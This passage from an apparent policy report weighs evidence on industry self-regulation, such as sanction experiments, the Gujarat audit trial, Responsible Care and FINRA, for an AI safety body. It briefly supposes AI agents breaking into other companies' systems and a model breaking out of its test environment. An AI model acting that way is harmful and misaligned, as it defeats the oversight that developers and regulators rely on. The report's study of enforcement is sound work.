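A firm under pressure can improve its appearance instead of its conduct. Heyes describes polluters that build "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of a plant that lower an inspector's chance of finding the illegal outlet. Braithwaite devotes a chapter of *Regulatory Capitalism* to what he calls regulatory ritualism, in which a firm follows the required procedures but loses sight of their purpose. An AI developer could do the same by writing a long safety framework that nobody consults when deciding whether to release a model.

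Heavier sanctions don't solve this problem and may make it worse. In one of Heyes's models, firms can spend money on making themselves harder to inspect. More frequent inspections or higher penalties make that spending more worthwhile, so the firm's conduct can get worse. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect, because hiding things works less well when inspectors look hard. For AI, this favours a few deep examinations, which include access to internal records and use tests the developer hasn't seen, over many routine document checks.

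Ayres and Braithwaite answer that friendly inspectors learn more. If good relations with a developer's staff raised p from 0.3 to 0.5 in the invented case, suspension would have to follow detection 40% of the time instead of 67%. This works only if employees can talk to inspectors safely. Friendly relations are also a problem for a body whose inspectors hope to be hired by the companies they inspect.

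### The same breach, different penalties

Under a responsive system, the penalty depends heavily on how the firm behaves after the breach. Baldwin and Black relay the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that a firm that causes widespread harm and then cooperates may fare better than one that commits a small breach and disputes it. Regulators can reduce this inconsistency by publishing guidelines, as FINRA does, but detailed guidelines make the system slower and more rigid.

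The unfairness of basing penalties on cooperation could be a legal problem for an AI body run by competitors. If the body suspended a developer that contested a finding but only warned a founding member that had apologised for a worse breach, the suspended developer would have good evidence for an antitrust complaint. The body could reduce that risk by setting a minimum penalty for each kind of breach, based on the possible harm, and letting cooperation affect only the penalty above that minimum.

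### Several regulators at once

Tit for tat works best when one regulator deals with one firm and each can interpret the other's actions. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement for Britain's environment and farming department and found that these conditions were often missing. For example, the department, local councils and the police shared responsibility for illegal rubbish dumping. Firms dealing with several regulators may not know whose demands matter, and can miss a clear warning from one among the messages from the others.

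A frontier developer could face an industry body, the FTC, several US states and the European Commission over the same incident. If the industry body praised it for reporting the incident and a state then used the report to sue, the developer would learn not to report the next one. Regulators might also wait for one another to act, which would lower q for all of them.

Gunningham and Grabosky see an opportunity in the same situation. Their version of the pyramid, as Baldwin and Black describe it, has three sides, one each for the state, private regulators such as trade associations, and companies themselves. When one side runs out of sanctions, another can take over. For example, an industry body that couldn't fine a developer might publish its finding, and a government department could then stop buying the developer's models. Braithwaite made a similar change to his own theory. On his website,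 he presents "networked escalation", in which a regulator enlists others as it moves up the pyramid, as the next step for dealing with powerful corporations.

Two bodies can together deter a developer that neither could deter alone. If each had a 25% chance of suspending the invented developer after a breach came to light, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act is about 44%. That is enough to deter the developer when p is 0.5. In practice the decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since the same lawyers and worried hospitals would lobby both.

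Baldwin and Black warn that coordination across institutions takes time and information, and that political differences hinder it. The institutions could do some of this work in advance by agreeing on who responds first to each kind of breach, what evidence they will share and when a case passes from one to another. A developer would then know that if it refused to pay the industry body's fine, its case would go to a public agency by a fixed date.

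## Laboratory and field experiments on sanctions, expulsion and audits

The theory of escalating sanctions makes assumptions about behaviour that experiments can test. One is that members of a group will punish each other even when doing so leaves them worse off. Economists have tested this mostly on university students playing for small sums. Another is that auditors report honestly on the members, which economists tested on several hundred factories in Gujarat, India.

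### The public-goods game

Most of the laboratory studies use a form of the public-goods game, in which each player gains by letting the others pay for something that benefits everyone. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each player in a group of four 20 tokens a round. A player could keep the tokens or put some of them into a common project. For every token in the project, each of the four received 0.4 tokens, whoever had contributed it.

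Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player ended the round with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. If one player kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that player ended with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

Safety work can have the same structure. If one developer's accident would bring restrictions on all of them, each developer benefits from the others' caution and saves money by skimping on its own safety work. The game leaves out people outside the industry whom an accident might hurt.

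### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students in Zurich from many fields other than economics. Each played ten rounds of the basic game and ten rounds with a punishment stage, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten. Forty students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, and the other 72 were randomly regrouped each round.

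An entirely selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round and, reasoning backwards, wouldn't do so earlier either. If all the students had been selfish and had known it, the punishment stage would have made no difference and nobody would have contributed anything. The longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), gives the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
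|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it, so the students must have expected others to punish. Punishment worked best in groups whose members stayed the same, where 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round. An industry body for frontier developers would be a similar group, since the same few companies would deal with one another for years.

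In the first round with punishment, though, the groups earned about 40% less than in the first round without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from round four, and the changing groups only from round nine. By the last round, the fixed groups were earning about 20% more than they did without punishment. Fehr and Gächter conclude that players had to carry out real punishments before the threat became fully credible. Over ten rounds, students in the fixed groups alone imposed 125 punishments on players who had held back tokens, while an industry body with five members might not discipline anyone that often in its whole existence.

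The students seem to have punished out of anger. In a separate questionnaire, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. The students' median rating of the anger they would feel was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Directors of an industry body would decide less angrily and on legal advice, so the experiment probably overstates how readily they would impose a sanction after finding a breach.

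Competitors might also punish for bad reasons. Some students punished players who had contributed *more* than average. Their explanations after the game suggested mistakes, revenge and a wish to earn more than the others. AI developers have a strong motive to out-earn each other, which is one reason to want an independent majority on the board.

### Choosing a group that punishes

Fehr and Gächter's students had to accept the rules they were given, whereas a developer can refuse to join a voluntary body. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested what happens when players have that choice. Their 84 participants played in seven groups of twelve. Before each round, each participant chose between two communities that both ran a public-goods game. Members could punish or reward each other in only one of them.

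Only about a third of participants chose the community with sanctions at first, but nearly everyone had moved there by the end, and its members cooperated strongly. Writing about the *Science* paper, the economist Giberson (2006) quotes its conclusion that the community without sanctions "becomes fully depopulated". *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories. It reproduced the result in five and found a weaker effect in the same direction in the other two.

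This looks encouraging for a body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might start small and attract the doubters later, but developers may lack the players' reason to move. In the game, only the members of a community shared in its project, so a player who stayed outside got nothing from their cooperation. A developer that stays out of an industry body, as Meta might, still benefits if the members' caution maintains public trust in AI. To draw it in, the body would have to offer members something that non-members can't get, such as a safe harbour.

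In *State or Nature* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), student players voted on whether to adopt a formal scheme of penalties, whose terms they set themselves, or leave punishment to individuals. The formal schemes were popular and efficient when they were free to set up. When they carried an up-front charge, players preferred informal punishment and did better with it. An AI body's examiners and testing equipment would be expensive, though their cost would be small compared with the revenue of a company like Google. Developers would also find it harder than the students did to fall back on informal punishment, because it could count as a group boycott under antitrust law.

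### Expulsion by vote

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let players vote members out of their group. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had to give, and these groups earned significantly more than groups that couldn't expel anyone. Players expelled only the lowest contributors.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues report in the working-paper version that contributions fell very sharply in the last round, when no expulsion vote would follow. The players had apparently been responding to the threat rather than forming a lasting habit of cooperation. But in Fehr and Gächter's game, players could still punish each other after the last round of contributions, and contributions stayed high.

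A developer could be in something like a last round if it expected Congress to replace the industry body within a year, or if it believed its next model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals. The prospect of losing its membership later would then have little influence on its current decision.

A follow-up experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, made the threat of expulsion much rarer. Participants played 15 rounds and could vote to remove others only once, after round 5. In one version, they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained. Players who faced this second vote contributed more in the rounds before it. This fits the theoretical case for penalties besides expulsion, because members who survive an expulsion vote can still be punished.

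Neither experiment provides much evidence about expulsion from a body that firms do not need to belong to. The experimenters set what an expelled player could still earn, and the player had no comparable game to join. This resembles the position of an expelled broker, but not that of a developer expelled from a voluntary association.

The voters in the experiment also lost little by expelling a player who contributed almost nothing, whereas an AI industry body might depend on its worst offender for funding. The companies voting to expel a member would also be its commercial rivals, so the lack of abuse among students is weak evidence that companies would be as fair.

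### Graduated penalties

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished larger shortfalls more heavily, although no one told them to. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of that player's earnings for the round. Players close to the average received far fewer points. In 89% of the 125 cases in the fixed groups, the punished player contributed more in the next round, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens.

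An enforcement pyramid also makes penalties heavier when a firm repeats an offence. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment couldn't do this, because the computer shuffled the order of the other players' contributions every round and nobody could tell whether someone who contributed little had done so before. The results support penalties proportionate to the breach, but they can't show whether penalties should also depend on a player's record.

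*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compares strict and graduated sanctions in an experimental game where players share a resource and can penalise each other. Under graduated sanctions, the penalty depends on how often and how badly a person has broken the rules before. The experiment builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fishing grounds and pasture, and who recommended graduated sanctions. The paper also considers the argument that people cooperate more under sanctions they have chosen themselves, because they see these as more legitimate.

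That comparison measures how people respond to being punished. The case for escalating sanctions in industry depends just as much on an industry body's reluctance to impose heavy penalties on a large firm. In a laboratory, a strict penalty is no harder to impose than a mild one. So even if strict penalties worked better among students, an industry body couldn't conclude that it should start with suspension.

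### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Players in these games see exactly what everyone has contributed, but an industry body has to find out how careful its members are. Most of the plans for AI rely on auditors to do this.

Gujarat has relied on private auditors since 1996, when its High Court ordered yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed certification from the board and had to renew it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

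But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants that disclosed a fee paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year trial involving 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

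1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

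The researchers also had engineers repeat the auditors' readings at a sample of the plants still under the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

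The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. A few bad firms therefore can't explain the old system's failure, since the same firms behaved better under different incentives.

The plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

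Of all these experiments, this one has the most direct lesson for AI. Under the White House accord, developers choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did. The Standards Authority plans to offer accreditation, which resembles the certificates that had failed to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. An industry body could make all four changes by assigning the auditors, pooling the fees, repeating some of the tests and paying for accuracy. Picking only one would be unwise, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. They also argue that some would fail alone. For instance, if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a higher official fee with a bribe. They do have some evidence on accuracy pay, since auditors' readings at the plants in the trial jumped when accuracy pay began, although the researchers had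 not randomised its timing.

Some of this would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and an auditor assigned to Anthropic one year may hope for consulting work from the company the next. Engineers can check a pollution reading by taking another, and testers can rerun a standard test on a model in much the same way, but no one can check an auditor's opinion on whether a company's internal controls would stop a rushed release by repeating a measurement.

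The auditors' honesty mattered to the plants because the pollution board could punish them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. These were small and medium-sized businesses, each with less than about $2 million in capital, and were unlikely to outlast a state government in court. Even so, between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, under either system, although the official penalty was closure. The White House accord has no comparable penalties. A developer's directors would learn more from more honest audits, but the audits wouldn't by themselves give the company a reason to change.

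### More inspections or better-aimed ones

Alongside the first trial, the same economists tested the board's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and had the board assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the trial group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the board became no more likely to find the extreme polluters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimate that an average inspection in the trial group cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because the random visits less often reached a plant likely to receive a serious penalty.

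When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial, so it is less certain than the trial's direct results. They also found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

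In terms of the deterrence condition, the extra visits raised the chance of detecting a breach, but mostly for breaches that carried small penalties. An AI body could easily make the same mistake. It could station inspectors at all five developers, but they would still have to choose what to examine, because each developer has thousands of employees and many models in training at any time. Inspectors who sampled documents at random would probably find plenty of late forms and might never find a model that had been breaking out of its test environment. Incident reports and tips from employees would help them decide what to examine.

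## Statistical studies of firms under industry bodies and escalating enforcement

The researchers in Gujarat chose at random which plants got the new auditors, so the two groups were alike at the start. Firms usually choose whether to join an industry body, so members and non-members may have differed before the body did anything. Anyone who compares them has to account for this selection.

If members of a safety body for AI developers had half as many serious incidents as non-members, the body might have made them more careful. But careful developers might instead have been the most likely to join, and the body might have changed nothing. Poor performers can also be the most eager to join, which economists call adverse selection. If developers with poor records join to improve their image, members can look worse than non-members even when the body has helped them.

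### Who joined Responsible Care

Much of the evidence on industry programmes comes from Responsible Care, which the US chemical makers' trade association started in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most Americans had come to dislike the whole industry. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, observes that associations impose such codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI developers who began drafting common rules after a summer of hacking incidents fit that pattern.

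Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices for organising environmental work, but each firm set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a membership, but it had never done so over the programme when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

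King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The number of member firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Federal law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted these releases by danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted the same as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

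Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were firms in more polluting lines of business, which looks like adverse selection. But large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, and they had a legitimate reason to join, since they lose the most when another firm's accident damages the industry's reputation.

Responsible Care is also limited evidence about which firms volunteer, because most members didn't choose it. They already belonged to a lobbying association that then made the programme compulsory. King and Lenox found little difference between firms that entered or left after 1990 and those whose membership didn't change, and no sign that heavy polluters rushed to join. A new AI body would be a better test.

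### Whether members polluted less

In King and Lenox's simpler comparison, which adjusted for a firm's size, fame and initial pollution, members improved more slowly than non-members. They also ran a "fixed effects" version, which removes lasting differences between firms by looking at changes within each firm. In this version the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate depended mostly on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

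The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that their result may instead reflect fuller reporting by members, which would have made them look dirtier.

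Their weakest assumption concerns output. A plant can pollute less because it is cleaner or because it is making less, and they had no direct figures on production. They relied partly on the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, which plants report to the government. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, warn that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

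Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection by using instruments, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the outcome. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, but each of its plants has its own pollution, so they could use regulatory pressure on a company's other plants as an instrument. For example, if local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones whose owners faced less pressure elsewhere can show the effect of membership itself. This method doesn't work for firms with a single plant, so for the full sample they used different instruments, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before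 Responsible Care existed.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would have offset nearly four years of reductions.

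The earlier version covered fewer plants, and its results were weaker. Its main estimate, for air pollution per employee, ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the effect could have been zero. Members' plants appeared about 20% dirtier than others before the correction for selection and 3% to 5% dirtier after it, so most of the difference came from the kind of firm that joined.

Dow's two plants also illustrate how the method could fail. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise and the calculation would wrongly attribute the increase to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran the usual tests on their instruments and found no sign of a problem, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

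The two teams' findings give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced pollution in its first decade or so. It's less certain that the program did harm, because the estimate of harm grew from near zero to 16% between versions of the same study, which suggests that it depends a good deal on the choice of plants and measures.

### The same programme and industrial accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also looked at accidents, where the programme seems to have worked. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instruments to correct for selection, and found that membership made accidents roughly two-thirds less likely.

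This suggests that a programme without penalties can change behaviour. Responsible Care had the same weak enforcement for accidents as for pollution. A plausible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a plant that emits somewhat more than it should attracts little notice. King and Lenox similarly argue that the association existed to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

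If that explanation is right, an AI industry body without sanctions might be fairly good at preventing embarrassing failures that make the news, such as agents breaking into another company's systems. It would be less effective against faults that outsiders can't see, such as a safety test that was rushed but happened not to miss any problems.

The accident result depends on the assumption that pressure on a firm over its pollution, which the instruments measure, affects accidents only by pushing the firm into Responsible Care. But a firm under pressure might tighten its management generally, and so have fewer accidents whether or not it joined.

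### Expulsion and outside pressure

Responsible Care is one programme, so it can't show what difference a power to expel would make. To find out, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the environmental programmes of four US trade associations in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), looking at whether each programme's members were cleaner or dirtier than other firms in the same business. Responsible Care had attracted poor performers, and they concluded that an explicit threat of expulsion can prevent this.

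Lenox and Nash set out to measure selection itself, so it isn't a confounder in their study. But they had only four programmes, each in a different industry. Foresters and chemical companies face different customers and campaigners, and any of those differences could explain why better firms joined one programme than another. A programme may also need good members before it can risk expelling bad ones, in which case the causation would be reversed.

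A government regulator can supply the pressure that an association lacks. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

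A firm that promises to police itself while a regulator is threatening it may only want the threat to go away, and the promise achieves that at once. Surveillance lasts longer, which may explain why the study found a different result for it. But regulators also tend to threaten firms they already suspect, so some of the difference may come from the firms. The study can't fully separate these explanations because nobody assigned threats at random.

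Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that the White House's pressure on developers to agree on common rules should matter less than how closely someone monitors them afterwards. Their finding on poor compliers also suggests that self-regulation works least well on the firms that most need to improve, which is discouraging for a voluntary body. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary deterrence.

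*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that Chinese firms certified by auditors under international management standards still varied in how far they complied. The firms chose their level of compliance partly according to how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. An AI developer's bank and hospital customers could apply the same pressure if they asked for more than a copy of the certificate.

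Responsible Care later added outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that a representative of the programme answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. By 2005 the association required independent certification of every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The estimates for the 1990s therefore describe a programme that relied on its members' word, and shouldn't be treated as evidence against one with real audits.

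### Misconduct among financial advisers

US brokers have to belong to FINRA, so researchers don't need to ask whether honest brokers were more likely to join. But compulsory membership also leaves no group of similar brokers outside FINRA to compare them with. Statistics can therefore show how much misconduct persists under an industry body with strong legal powers, but not how much there would be without that body.

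In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined all 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the US from 2005 to 2015. The data come from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of customer disputes and disciplinary events (PLANADVISER, *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*). About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the figure was above 15%. Roughly a third of the offenders were repeat offenders.

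Few of these complaints were trivial, as the median payment for damages was $40,000. Egan and colleagues report that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so a firm or regulator could have used past misconduct to identify advisers who were more likely to offend.

Firms did punish offenders. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did were working in financial services again within a year, according to International Adviser, a trade publication. About 72 of every 100 offenders would therefore still be in the industry a year later, including the roughly 50 who kept their jobs and the 22 who returned. Some of the other 28 would have retired or changed careers anyway.

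The advisers who found new jobs tended to join firms with more misconduct on record. Egan and colleagues describe some firms as "specializing" in misconduct and serving customers who don't know enough to avoid them. Misconduct was more common at firms with retail customers, and in counties with many elderly people, high incomes and low levels of education. Other firms kept clean records and used them to attract better-informed clients.

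Firing an adviser does little if another firm will hire them. Expulsion by FINRA is supposed to prevent this, but FINRA rarely uses it, and an expelled adviser can sometimes keep selling financial products as an insurance agent under a different regulator. Egan and colleagues write in their slides that so much repeat offending is "not consistent with swift and harsh punishment".

The figures depend on misconduct being detected and recorded, so they miss advisers who hide it well. They also include advisers whose firms paid to settle doubtful complaints. Brokers can also ask arbitrators to delete entries from their records. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), found that brokers who had won such deletions were much more likely than average to offend again, so the public record probably understates how many dangerous brokers there are.

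For AI, the figures on individuals are most relevant to the people who run safety programmes. If a developer fired a manager for hiding a dangerous test result, a rival could hire that manager the next month. An industry body could require members to check a shared disciplinary record before hiring for senior safety posts, but FINRA's experience suggests that a record alone wouldn't stop members from hiring people with past misconduct. If members jointly refused to hire such people, they would face the same antitrust problems as in a boycott.

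### Heavier penalties for repeat polluters

Enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a better test of escalation, because its penalties depend on a plant's record. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". It then faces closer attention and much heavier fines until it fixes the problem. This resembles Harrington's model, in which firms can move between two groups, one treated more strictly than the other.

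Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated the effects of this escalation in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), using records of plants in heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The EPA deliberately applied strict enforcement to the worst plants, so simply comparing them with plants under lighter enforcement would have made strict enforcement appear to cause pollution.

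Blundell and colleagues built a model of the plant's decision. Each quarter, a plant that has broken the rules can pay for equipment to cut its pollution or wait. Waiting saves money now but risks another inspection, a fine and a move to high-priority status. They estimated what investment, fines and high-priority status would have to cost plants to explain their recorded behavior. They let these costs differ between plants, because some delay far longer than others in the same position. Then they changed the enforcement rule in the model and calculated how the plants would respond.

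Pollution damage would be an estimated 164% higher if fines no longer rose with a plant's record. Most plants also found high-priority status burdensome apart from the fines, which supports the idea that closer scrutiny can work as a penalty.

The estimate is large, but it is the model's prediction of what would happen if the EPA stopped escalating, which nobody has observed. The model assumes that managers understand how the agency will treat them and plan several quarters ahead. A manager who underestimates the danger of high-priority status would respond to it less than the model predicts. The calculation also changes the penalties but holds the rest of the EPA's behaviour fixed, and an agency with flat fines might well inspect more often.

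The EPA can also enforce its fines in court, so a voluntary industry body could sort firms the same way and still not get the same result.

### Responsive regulation as firms experienced it

Blundell and colleagues measured escalation under a fixed policy. Ayres and Braithwaite instead described a regulator that adjusts its tone and penalties to how a firm behaves. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested that idea in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They surveyed large Australian companies about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator, and used the answers from companies it had investigated.

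They distinguished tit for tat from what they called restorative justice, in which the regulator treats the firm with respect and tries to repair the relationship after a breach. The survey asked firms how the regulator had treated them, what they thought of it and how they had handled compliance since.

Nielsen and Parker found that tit for tat was rare in practice. Where it occurred, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' conduct, but none that it improved their attitudes. Respectful treatment was associated with better attitudes but no clear change in conduct.

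A survey at a single point in time can't show whether kind treatment or cooperation came first. A firm that was already cooperative would probably be treated more kindly and remember that treatment more favorably. Firms also reported on their own compliance, and few admit violations even on a confidential form. The regulator seldom played tit for tat, so the survey was only a weak test of that strategy, and the small effect doesn't prove that it fails.

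The finding on attitudes is still useful to an AI body. A friendly meeting isn't evidence that a developer has changed anything, so inspectors should go back to check.

### What the disagreements turn on

Drawing on this research, Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside coercion, either from campaigning groups or through the threat of government regulation. He says they also have an impartial way to check compliance, often through third parties, and a forum for changing the rules. Short and Toffel's results on surveillance fit this account, as does the Chinese firms' attention to their customers. The case for expulsion is weaker than the case for outside checks because most of it rests on Lenox and Nash's four programmes.

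Researchers disagree about whether voluntary programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some economists find that the programmes reduce pollution substantially and others, "with equal conviction", that they do nothing or make it worse. The contrast between accidents and pollution in Responsible Care suggests that the answer depends partly on which outcome a researcher studies. The programmes also differ, and some of the favourable results come from government-run schemes, where a regulator was already present.

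The studies also seem to disagree about threats, but the difference can be explained by what inspectors are able to check. In Short and Toffel's study, threats seemed to make companies less likely to keep promises to regulate themselves, whereas Blundell and colleagues estimate that rising penalties led plants to invest in equipment. EPA inspectors can see whether a plant has installed the equipment and stopped violating its limits, but it's much harder to see whether a company has sincerely begun to police itself. Escalating penalties would therefore work better for an AI body if they applied to breaches of specific duties, such as submitting a model for testing or reporting an incident within three days, than if they applied to a poor "safety culture".

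### From thousands of plants to five developers

None of these methods would work on a register of frontier developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which leaves no one to compare the members with. Even if two of five developers stayed out, the sample would be far too small. The earlier Responsible Care estimate drew on about 1,500 firms and still had a range 14 percentage points wide. With five firms that varied as much, the range would be about 17 times wider, or around 240 points, which is too wide to distinguish a programme that halved the harm from one that doubled it.

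A large developer also has more influence over its regulator than a chemical plant does. Blundell's model treats the enforcement policy as something a plant cannot change, which is reasonable for one plant among thousands. Estimates of how firms respond to a fixed policy would overstate the policy's effect on a firm that can get it changed.

The harms also differ in how often they occur. Factories pollute every day, so a researcher can track the total over time. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. The AI failures that worry people most may never have happened before, so a developer with a clean record could be careful or lucky.

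An industry body with five members can study each of them in far more detail than anyone could study 3,000 plants, including near misses and internal decisions as well as disasters, but it needs records to do so. King and Lenox note that their research was possible only because US law forced chemical plants to publish what they released, and that in many industries it would have been almost impossible. AI has no equivalent register that covers every frontier developer in a common format. If an industry body started one, with one definition of an incident for all members and some outside checking of the entries, later researchers could at least see whether a developer's conduct changed after a warning or a fine.

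## Case histories of co-regulation in other industries

Nobody can run studies like these on five AI developers, so some of the evidence has to come from the histories of particular industries. A case history that follows a dispute from the first warning to the outcome can show how a sanction works and that a given result is possible, but not how often that result occurs. Writers also prefer crises to quiet years, so the best-known cases include more collapses and rescues than a representative sample would.

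Nuclear power, auditing, children's websites, newspapers and online platforms all offer useful case histories. They can be compared by what sanctions the body overseeing each industry could impose, why firms needed its approval, what it did when a firm defied it, and what happened next.

### Nuclear power: INPO and Peach Bottom

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had realised that an accident at one company's plant could close everyone's. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation.

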